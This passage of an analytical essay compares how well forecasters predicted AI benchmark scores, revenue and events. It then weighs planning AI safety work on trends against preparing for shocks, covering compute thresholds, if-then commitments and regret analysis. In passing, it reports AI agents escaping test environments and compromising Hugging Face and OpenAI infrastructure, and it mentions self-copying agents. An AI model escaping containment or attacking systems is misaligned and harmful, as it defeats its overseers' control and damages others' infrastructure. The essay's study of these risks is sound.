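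Precursors are more useful for tracking whether the risk at one lab is rising or falling, provided the lab searches for them equally hard each year and its AI systems do not become much better at causing damage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that incident figures from OpenAI and Anthropic depend on how much the companies invest in detection. If the companies also published how many agent runs they had checked, forecasters could distinguish better monitoring from worse behaviour.

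## Have forecasters been more accurate, and agreed more, on trend-like questions?

Replacing a question about an event with one about a rate or a level helps only if people forecast rates and levels better than events, either by making smaller errors or by beating a simple rule such as "nothing will change" by a wider margin.

### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years on

In 1988 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same question about a slightly different list, and also asked them about 40 possible border changes and secessions. By 2022, when the last deadlines passed, India, Pakistan and North Korea had declared themselves nuclear powers, and nine of the 40 border changes and secessions had happened.

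The table compares the scores that Tetlock and colleagues report with those of a rule that always gives the overall frequency of change as its forecast. The rule has an unfair advantage, since nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

| Forecasts | Average Brier score | The rule's score | Improvement on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.034 | 0.078 | 56% |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.057 | 0.076 | 25% |
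| Borders, specialists | 0.097 | 0.128 | 24% |
| Borders, others | 0.092 | 0.128 | 28% |

Nuclear declarations were rarer than border changes, which made it easier to get low (better) scores on them, so the raw scores make borders look much harder for everyone. Compared with the rule, non-specialists did about equally well on both subjects, and only the nuclear weapons specialists did notably better.

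The subjects do differ on another measure, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen change that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 50%. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report that nuclear specialists scored 98% on forecasts five years ahead and 97% on forecasts 25 years ahead. For other people the score fell from 93% to 89%, and on borders it fell from 86% to 75%.

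The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that nuclear proliferation has more regular causes than border changes do. A government needs certain technical means and a strong enough motive, and specialists can check for both. Borders change for so many different reasons that knowing about one dispute helps little in forecasting another. A known mechanism can therefore make an event easier to forecast, as it can with a trend.

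Tetlock and colleagues admit that the study has serious weaknesses. Only four of the 1988 participants counted as nuclear specialists, forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and the researchers deliberately chose slow-changing subjects. The nuclear result also depends on just three countries. But the specialists' advantage remained when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had all acquired nuclear weapons.

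Both subjects consisted of events, so the study can't show whether people forecast trends better. The larger project it came from gives little reason to think they do, because its specialists had trouble beating base rates both on changes of leader and policy and on economic indicators, which are quantities.

### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Of its 172 questions, 38 have known answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On those 38, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a mechanical rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend.

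The institute gives two reasons: many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, and others were about slow-moving quantities whose trends continued. The second reason supports the idea that some quantities are predictable, but extrapolation predicted them, and the forecasters' judgement added nothing. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one in the top sixth, but the median still didn't clearly beat extrapolation.

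Forecasts of some quantities were far off. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Facilities that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

On AI, the forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected too little. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what actually happened:

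| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups gave the lowest probability to the olympiad medal, the only event among the four. That fits the view that events are harder to forecast, but this is only one event, and its deadline was later than those for the benchmark scores.

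Forecasters had already underestimated progress on MATH in a 2021 contest, run by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group, to forecast four benchmarks. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt 2022) reports that the best score on MATH was 6.9% at the start and that forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, from a result published on the day of the deadline. The forecast would have looked far better if that result had come out a day later. The forecasters also expected too little progress on MMLU (57% against an actual 68%) and slightly too much on a test of whether image recognition withstands deliberate interference.

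MATH became easier to forecast once scores had risen from their low early levels. In July 2022, Steinhardt published a forecast for the following June. The result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). The crowd forecast on Metaculus was about as accurate. But superforecasters in the XPT's first round, most of whom had missed the 50.3% result, gave only a 5% chance that MATH scores would pass 55% by 2024.

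### Benchmarks, risk levels and revenue in 2025

For its 2025 survey, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast benchmark scores and some of AI's wider effects by the end of the year. Epoch AI helped to analyse the results:

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
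| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Will OpenAI raise its cybersecurity risk level from low to medium? | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| Will it raise its level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high? | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
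| Will it raise its level for persuasion from medium to high? | Medium | 40% chance | None; OpenAI dropped the category |
| Will it raise its level for model autonomy from low to medium? | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

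Where the table gives two starting scores, the second includes OpenAI's o3 model, whose results came out around the time of the survey.

The benchmark forecasts were good. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was off by an average of 10 percentage points, while assuming no change from the later starting scores would have been off by 30. But no change is a weak baseline for scores rising this fast, and extending recent trends might have done as well as the forecasters. The largest error was on Cybench, partly because some respondents thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores in hacking. Those respondents may have understood the technology well enough but misjudged what companies would do.

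The three risk-level forecasts that resolved have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Three questions, all decided by one company, are very little evidence about events in general. The largest error was on chemical and biological risks, where many respondents didn't expect AI to give non-experts much useful help.

Revenue has a past record, yet the median forecast was only about half the actual result. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' total had reached about $6.4 billion by December. Applying the median respondent's growth factor of 3.4 to that total would have given a forecast of about $22 billion. The outdated figure therefore explains around half of the miss in percentage terms,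 and faster growth than respondents expected explains the rest.

These respondents were not especially sceptical about AI. AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media, and half of the respondents expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030. Their forecasts weren't all too low, since they overestimated public concern about AI threefold.

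### Forecasts overtaken before their deadline

More recent forecasts have mostly been too low as well. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September of that year. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. Both forecasts were higher than most people's.

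Todd found similar errors on quantities outside the benchmarks:

- **Work.** Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.
- **Revenue.** Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, gave the largest AI company $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

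He blames his errors partly on the trend he chose. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old one and the new one. He also extended benchmark scores in a straight line when they were still near the bottom of their curve.

The worst forecasts were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

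Todd's timing makes forecasters look somewhat worse than they were. He wrote in October about many forecasts for the end of December. An early count finds more forecasts that were too low, because those can fail before the deadline, while a forecast that is too high can't be confirmed as wrong until the deadline arrives. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. He was right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

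Forecasts in the LEAP survey of April and May 2026 began to look too low even before the survey closed. Panellists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

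Simple extrapolation could have produced a similar forecast or a much better one, and the hard part was choosing which past period's trend to extend. Starting at 1.5 hours, METR's original doubling time of seven months gives 3.4 hours by the end of December, the same as the experts' median. The 4.3-month doubling time that METR had estimated in January gives 5.8 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6 hours. Both doubling times are for the 50% horizon, so these calculations assume that the 80% horizon grows at the same rate.

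### AI forecasters on data series and events

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test comes closest to comparing the two kinds of question directly. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from recorded series such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are "market questions" from forecasting and betting sites, and many of these are about one-off events.

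AI systems caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions first, in May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. By July, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions in early results, but only two did on market questions, one of them from the company Cassi AI. On both kinds of question together, the institute could not rule out that Cassi's system and the superforecasters are equally accurate (p = 0.41). The institute notes that dataset questions suit AI because they reward looking up a lot of data and working out base rates.

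Market questions are not a fully independent test of forecasters, because forecasters see the market's current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 sets of forecasts with the prices shown to the forecasters. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, on an index where always forecasting 50% scores 50. With the price they scored 68.1, and they would have scored 70.9 by copying it. Nearly all of their accuracy on market questions therefore came from the market price. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that such copying can make a claim of human-level forecasting circular.

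The human side of the comparison is also weak. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that they worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating that usually improve their forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

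Good Judgment also argues that the two categories overlap. ForecastBench counts "Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record?" as a market question, although it will be resolved from a temperature series and past temperatures are a good guide. It counts questions about share prices as dataset questions, although daily price movements are close to random. The order in which AI caught up is therefore only weak evidence that data series are easier to forecast than events.

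Metaculus compares AI systems with people who forecast the same questions in the same season. In the second quarter of 2025, its professional forecasters beat a team of AI systems by 20 points per question. By summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, far too small to be significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual AI system.

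### Agreement is not accuracy

Researchers can measure how far forecasters agree long before any result arrives. In LEAP, each panellist gives a middle forecast and a range. Murphy and colleagues divide the total variation in experts' forecasts into two parts:

total variation = average uncertainty within each expert's range + disagreement between experts

Experts' own uncertainty accounts for 49% of the total and disagreement between experts for 51%. The differences between experts are therefore about as large as a typical expert's own uncertainty. These percentages combine many questions, so they don't show whether experts agree more on trend-like ones.

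Experts have disagreed widely on individual questions of both kinds. When asked how much of the revenue from new American drugs in 2040 will come from drugs discovered with AI, a quarter of experts said more than half and another quarter said less than a tenth. That question asks for a quantity, but one that has little history and lies far in the future. When asked whether AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter gave a probability above 81% and another quarter gave one below 30%.

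Medians can hide such disagreement. Experts and superforecasters differed by only three years in their median dates for AGI, and by six minutes on METR's time horizon at the end of 2026. But when LEAP asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, the median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. If the growth experts expected during 2026 continued, AI would reach eight hours in late 2027. So the median expert either expected progress to slow or didn't connect the two answers.

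The XPT's groups disagreed more. Experts gave the AI outcomes that occurred between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. Experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, nine times the superforecasters' 1%. By ratio, the groups disagreed most about this question, which was the most event-like. But they were 8 percentage points apart on AGI and 12 apart on the MATH benchmark, so whether they agreed more on trend-like questions depends on how one measures disagreement.

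Forecasters can also agree and all be wrong. All three LEAP groups forecast a time horizon between 3 and 3.5 hours, and METR measured 3.1 hours within weeks. The groups may have agreed because they started from the same figure and applied the same older growth rate. Superforecasters disagreed widely about LiveCodeBench Pro, but most were pessimistic. Only a quarter of them expected AI to reach 60% on its hard problems by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

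The formula for companies whose shocks are correlated also applies to forecasters' errors. If 169 people make independent errors of the same typical size, averaging their forecasts reduces the error by 92%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces it by only 29%, and adding more people barely reduces it further.

In Tetlock's data, nuclear specialists in 1997 put the risk of nuclear war over the next ten years at 5%, while other people put it at 13%. The specialists scored better because no war happened. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better). When a whole profession thinks a disaster is unlikely, a good record in years without one is weak evidence that it is right about the risk.

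### Sorting the AI results by kind and horizon

The AI forecasts can be sorted by what people were forecasting and how far ahead they looked:

| | Up to about a year ahead | Further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Of the 2025 survey's five, two nearly exact and three wrong by 7 to 20 points; MATH in 2022 wrong by 38 | Mostly too low, including the XPT's three benchmarks and Todd's two |
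| Other quantities | Revenue about half the result; AI-assisted work too low; public concern three times too high | *AI 2027*'s revenue figure about 40% too low |
| Events | OpenAI's risk levels forecast about as well as by coin toss | Olympiad gold and a Millennium Prize Problem thought very unlikely |

Forecasters did best on benchmark scores up to a year ahead. They did much worse on other quantities over the same period, so not every quantity was easy to forecast. They also did worse on benchmarks when they looked further ahead. This pattern fits the view that predictability is a matter of degree better than it fits a sharp line between trends and events. On that view, predictability falls as forecasts look further ahead and as the quality of the past record declines.

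The table has too few events to show how much harder they are to forecast. It also mixes errors in percentage points with probabilities, which can't be compared directly. A proper comparison would measure how much more accurate forecasters were than the same simple rule on each kind of question, and most of these studies didn't report that for AI alone.

The misses are also not independent. Nearly all the forecasts of AI's abilities were too low, and many of those made since 2024 were probably too low for the same reason, which is that progress sped up after the first reasoning models. A forecaster who underestimated that change would have been wrong about FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon together. Counting these as three separate failures of trend forecasting would exaggerate the evidence, as would counting three successes if progress had stayed slow.

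Another problem is that people can change the labels once they know the results. A defender of trend forecasting could reasonably argue that MATH wasn't trend-like in 2021, because scores were below 7%, and that revenue wasn't either, because it depended on three companies. But FrontierMath also started low, at 2% before o3, and the 2025 forecast for it was almost exactly right. Anyone who excuses the MATH miss because of the low starting score should also suspect that the FrontierMath forecast was right by luck.

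Forecasters can avoid this problem by labelling questions before they resolve. The XPT questions that resolve next, in 2030, include quantities, such as American spending on computing research, and events, such as Bostrom's verdict on AGI. If researchers publish a label and a simple extrapolation or base rate for each question now, they can later compare the two kinds without choosing the categories to fit the answers.

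## How should AI safety work be divided between expected trends and unexpected events?

Much safety work is useful only if it is ready before the AI systems that need it, and trends help planners decide when to start. Suppose researchers need 18 months to develop a way of monitoring AI agents, and developers will need it once the best model scores 28 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) than today's. At 14 points a year, the rate since 2024, a 28-point gain will take 24 months, so the researchers could wait six months before starting. If progress doubled to 28 points a year, the gain would take 12 months, and the researchers would finish six months late even if they started today.

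In a review of its own safety policy, Anthropic (2026) describes supporting a long laboratory trial to learn how much its models add to biological risk. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. Evaluators can start earlier by using the capability trend to design a trial and recruit participants before the model exists. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, so evaluators also need to keep writing new tests.

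### A legal threshold that changes its meaning

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models will pass a higher threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP. Notable models are state of the art, highly cited or otherwise historically important. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025.

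| Scenario | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off after current projects | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads to more developers | About 80 | 528 |

Epoch AI projected the compute of the largest training run each year, then assumed that other models would be spread below it much as they have been since 2010. In the median scenario, the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year and the number of notable models released each year grows by 18%.

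A threshold that covered one model in early 2025 would therefore cover more than 200 by 2030. Suppose a regulator must evaluate every new model above the threshold, and each evaluation takes two person-years. Between 2027 and 2030, the regulator would need about 140 evaluators in the median scenario, 35 in the conservative one and 300 in the aggressive one. It could safely hire the first 35 now and decide about the rest as the number of models above the threshold rises.

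The true workload could be larger, because Epoch AI counts only new training runs. DeepSeek made its R1 model by training V3 further, so Epoch AI counts the two as one model, but a law might count them separately. The projection will also be hard to check, because developers now disclose so little about their training compute.

Legislators could raise the threshold about fivefold a year to keep it near the frontier, but whether they should depends on the law's purpose. The threshold has to rise if they want to monitor only the few most advanced models. If the aim is to cover all models above a certain level of danger, raising it could let dangerous ones through, because better methods make it possible to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2030 will match one that would have needed 3.2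 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025. The growth in training compute and the improvement in methods are both foreseeable, so legislators can write a timetable for reviewing the threshold into the original law.

### Preparations that help in many emergencies

Governments can't predict from trends whether their next AI emergency will be a stolen model, an escaped agent or a chip blockade, but some preparations would help with all of them. Suppose there are five kinds of emergency, each with an independent 3% chance of happening every year. A plan for one kind has a 3% chance of being useful in a given year, while a plan that works for all five has a 14% chance. If both plans cost the same, the general plan is the better choice as long as it is more than about a fifth as effective in each emergency as a plan made specifically for it.

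Incident reporting is one such preparation, because a lab that learns how agents escaped from a rival's tests can check its own tests for the same weakness. Response plans specify in advance who may shut a model down and whom to call, and exercises let people find gaps in those plans before a real incident. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger incident response and security, and for public institutions that can evaluate models before release. It draws on the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI sells AI to cyber defenders, so it has an interest in some of these proposals, but better security would help against criminals, hostile governments and disobedient agents.

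Anthropic's experience suggests that AI companies can easily prepare too narrowly. Karnofsky (2026), who led the latest rewrite of the company's safety policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old version led staff to focus on preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He thinks the main measure, limiting how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, was a reasonable bet. But he worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of threats.

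Spare capacity matters because emergencies don't arrive evenly. Suppose one team investigates incidents in turn, the incidents arrive at random, and each takes two weeks on average, with widely varying lengths (an exponential distribution). Queueing theory gives the average wait before an investigation starts as:

2 weeks × u/(1 − u)

Here u is the share of time that the team is busy. An incident waits two weeks if the team is busy half the time and 18 weeks if it is busy 90% of the time. A manager who sees a half-idle team's spare time as waste and cuts it may therefore make the team slower to respond.

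Funders can also prepare for unexpected events by leaving some money uncommitted. A funder that has promised its whole budget by March can't pay for a study that an accident in September makes urgent. But holding money back delays some grants, and delays matter more when AI is improving quickly.

Other reserves take years to build. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments can wait until they observe job losses before expanding support for workers, but only if retraining programmes and money for unemployment insurance are already in place.

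### Commitments that need no date

People who disagree about when a dangerous ability will appear can still agree on what to do when it does. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Karnofsky, describes promises that if a model has ability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay its work if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon, the developer would have to keep users from getting that help and terrorists from stealing the model. Someone who expects the ability next year can support this commitment because they expect it to bring safeguards soon, while someone who expects the ability in 30 years can support it because it requires little more than regular testing until then.

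Developers test for the dangerous ability with easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology, because testing it directly would mean letting novices build weapons. A model that fails the easy task probably can't do the hard one, but passing shows only that the model may be close to having the dangerous ability. The primer therefore suggests a buffer that makes the safeguards compulsory before the model clearly has the ability.

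An if-then commitment doesn't specify when an ability will appear, but the developer still needs to estimate the date in order to prepare. If the safeguards take two years to build, the developer has to start two years before the ability appears or be willing to stop and wait. The primer recommends that companies use their own capability forecasts to plan the work.

### How the commitments have fared

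Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

The clearest success came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated stronger safeguards to keep its models from helping people make chemical and biological weapons. These included classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so hard to trick without something like the policy, because many teams with other priorities had to cooperate. He is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

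The thresholds proved harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. It activated the safeguards because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but nine months later it still had no convincing evidence that the risk was high. That uncertainty weakened its case for asking governments and rivals to act. The policy also made honest assessment harder, because declaring that a model had passed one of the next thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop development. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the abilities in question, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result.

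In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It kept its existing safeguards, turned some of the more demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry, and promised to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals. It argued mainly that a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals. In comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, critics replied that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected such policies to work by leading to regulation, and had discussed escape clauses from the start. Williams and Freund came to think the change was better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't keep, though they fear that rivals will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

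OpenAI's framework faced a similar test that August. Its highest cybersecurity level, Critical, applies to a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that after several days of testing, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this level. OpenAI isolated the test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and halted any work on Astra that did not meet the new controls.

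On 1 September, 25 days after that announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the company's first Critical one. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reports that OpenAI still planned to release the model soon, with its strongest cyber features limited to a small group of testers. OpenAI accepted that the limits would block some legitimate defensive work and might interrupt tasks unrelated to security.

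OpenAI did what its framework required without having to predict the date. But the warning came late, because OpenAI's agents had already escaped from their test environments at least three times in the three weeks before the August announcement. The company had deliberately lowered its safeguards for those tests, and it believes its normal safeguards would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. The delay to Astra was also short, which is compatible with Karnofsky's prediction in February that no leading company would slow down significantly because of such a policy.

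Sarma and colleagues distrust automatic tripwires because AI has passed professional examinations and reached mass use without any dramatic change in policy. *Retroactive if-then commitments* argues that AI has already met, or nearly met, conditions that people might have set in 2020, such as behaving deceptively, and that companies should now pause. But nobody had specified a response to those milestones beforehand, and in hindsight it is easy to choose conditions that have already been met. By contrast, OpenAI had specified a response to the Critical rating in advance, and it did respond.

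Someone still has to predict which abilities will matter. Anthropic had been assessing cyber operations without making them a formal category, and its February policy removed the earlier references to them. Six months later, OpenAI gave its first Critical rating, which was for cybersecurity.

Karnofsky concludes that these policies work best when the goal is ambitious but achievable. Anthropic could not have achieved protection against the best-resourced governments in the time it expected to have, so committing to it mostly distorted the company's planning. Outsiders should treat a voluntary commitment as evidence of what a company will probably do, and make their own arrangements in case the company doesn't follow through.

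### Expected value and regret

Robust decision making means looking for a plan that works acceptably in many possible futures, instead of the plan that works best in the most likely future. One way to compare plans is by regret, the gap between what a plan achieves and what the best available plan would have achieved in the same future.

Suppose a funder is choosing between three plans. The trend plan spends everything on work scheduled by the trends, the robust plan spends everything on general preparations, and the mixture does some of both. The payoffs are invented:

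| Plan | Payoff if the trend holds | Payoff if a shock comes | Expected payoff with a 20% chance of a shock | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend plan | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 7 |
| Robust plan | 6 | 7 | 6.2 | 4 |
| Mixture | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 2 |

The trend plan has the highest expected payoff, but if a shock comes, it leaves the funder 7 points worse off than the robust plan would. The mixture never falls more than 2 points short of the best choice, so a funder who wants to minimize the largest possible shortfall would choose it.

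If p is the chance of a shock, the trend plan and the mixture have the same expected payoff when:

10(1 − p) = 8(1 − p) + 5p

This gives p = 2/7, or about 29%. Above that, the mixture is better than the trend plan, and above 50% the robust plan is better than both.

The common advice to plan on trends and insure against events means choosing the mixture. Whether this is good advice depends partly on how long the plan has to last. With a single 3% yearly risk, the chance of at least one shock passes 2/7 only after 11 years. With five independent risks of 3% each, it passes 2/7 after a little over two years. A one-year budget can therefore rely heavily on the trend, while a five-year plan needs insurance, preferably insurance that covers several risks.

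The advice also assumes that the first money spent on insurance does the most good. If half the money bought half the benefit of each plan, the mixture's payoff would be 8 if the trend held and only 3.5 if a shock came. Whatever the chance of a shock, funding one of the two plans alone would then have an expected payoff at least as high as the mixture's. Diminishing returns are plausible for safety work, since a first response plan and a first set of trained investigators probably help more than the tenth of each.

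The size of the possible loss matters even more. If the trend plan's payoff in a shock were −20 instead of 0, the mixture would have the higher expected payoff whenever the chance of a shock exceeded 7%. Choosing by regret alone can be wasteful because it ignores probability. With only a 1% chance of a shock, this rule would still select the mixture in the original table, even though its expected payoff would be almost 2 points lower than the trend plan's.

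### Bets on one lab or one government

Some safety work can't be spread across many possible futures. A researcher who joins a lab has to choose which one, and a policy adviser usually works with one government. Suppose a monitoring method built into one lab's systems is worth 10 if that lab leads when the method is ready and 2 if it doesn't, while a method that works anywhere is worth 5. The specialised method has the higher expected value only if the lab's chance of leading is above 37.5%. In the earlier example, a lab 3 points ahead of four equal rivals had a 41% chance of leading after one year and a 31% chance after three. On these numbers, a one-year project could reasonably depend on the current leader, but a three-year project should work at any lab.

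Work inside one lab can still spread if others copy it. After Anthropic introduced its biological safeguards, several other companies built similar classifiers. Researchers can make copying more likely by publishing their methods and not relying on features that only one company's systems have. Funders can also support people at several labs, though each group will then be smaller.

### Is preparing for everything too thin?

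A general response plan cannot replace some specific preparations. If a blockade closed Taiwan's chip factories, practised emergency staff could not make up for the lost chips. Specific preparation makes sense when an event is fairly likely, very damaging and impossible to handle with general measures. For other events, shared capacity largely avoids spreading resources too thinly, because the same investigators, reserve funds and secure systems can serve many emergencies.

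Sarma and colleagues warn that planners can use a small chance of catastrophe to justify almost any precaution. Money spent on remote risks isn't available for present ones, and badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups. They recommend prioritising capacities that are useful whenever advanced AI arrives, such as technical expertise and the ability to evaluate models. They also recommend stating openly when a policy makes sense only on a particular timeline.

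### When the trend plan is late

The forecasting record shows that AI capabilities have recently risen above trend more often than they have fallen below it, so a plan that assumes the trend will continue can be late. Todd, whose own forecasts were mostly too low, now finds that expecting AI company leaders' six-month predictions to come true within six to 18 months would have worked well. But he found that rule after seeing the results, so it may not work for the next 18 months.

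Planners can reduce this problem by scheduling for an early date rather than the middle forecast. In the monitoring example, a team that allowed for doubled progress would have needed to start six months ago. Starting early has little downside when the results last, as with trained evaluators or secure computers. The downside is larger when the results go out of date, as with benchmarks, or when a mistake would be hard to undo, as with strict regulation. For measures with a larger downside, a government can make an if-then commitment, preparing the rule now and applying it only once tests show that models have the relevant ability.

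### Where forecasting effort is best spent

The funder's example also shows the value of better information. With a 20% chance of a shock, the best plan has an expected payoff of 8. Suppose a study would reveal whether the true chance is 5% or 35%, with both equally likely. The funder would keep the trend plan at 5% and switch to the mixture at 35%, which would raise the expected payoff from 8 to about 8.2. A study that only moved the estimate from 20% to 25% would be worth nothing to this funder, because it wouldn't change the decision.

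Suppose the funder instead pays for a warning system that can't predict shocks but detects them early enough to change course and get a payoff of 5 instead of 0. The expected payoff rises from 8 to 9, a gain more than four times as large as the one from the study. The advantage shrinks if the system gives false alarms or if shocks come too quickly for anyone to react. A blockade might allow weeks for a response, but an agent copying itself to other computers might allow only minutes.

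Measuring trends frequently also provides a kind of early warning. The 2024 acceleration in ECI scores, for example, was large enough that the extra growth would exceed the measurement error in a leading model's score after about five months. Someone who checked once a year could take more than twice as long to notice. Sarma and colleagues likewise think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative abilities appeared in the late 2020s, and they want systems that check for breaks in trends as well as extending them.

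Nardo (2026) gives a reason to shift effort towards events. He argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that extending trends worked well while AI's future depended mainly on technology, but that politics, geopolitics and the economy increasingly shape it. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly predicted AI agents and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024, but wrongly predicted that the internet would split into ideological camps. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo also worked on, predicted that China would centralise its AI labs by mid-2026, but this has not happened.

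Two scenarios with a shared author are limited evidence, but they are consistent with the general difficulty of forecasting single events. Nardo may be right that political questions now matter more, but more forecasting won't necessarily answer them. A funder might gain more by preparing for both a US-China deal and a US-China race than by revising its estimate of a deal from 30% to 35%.

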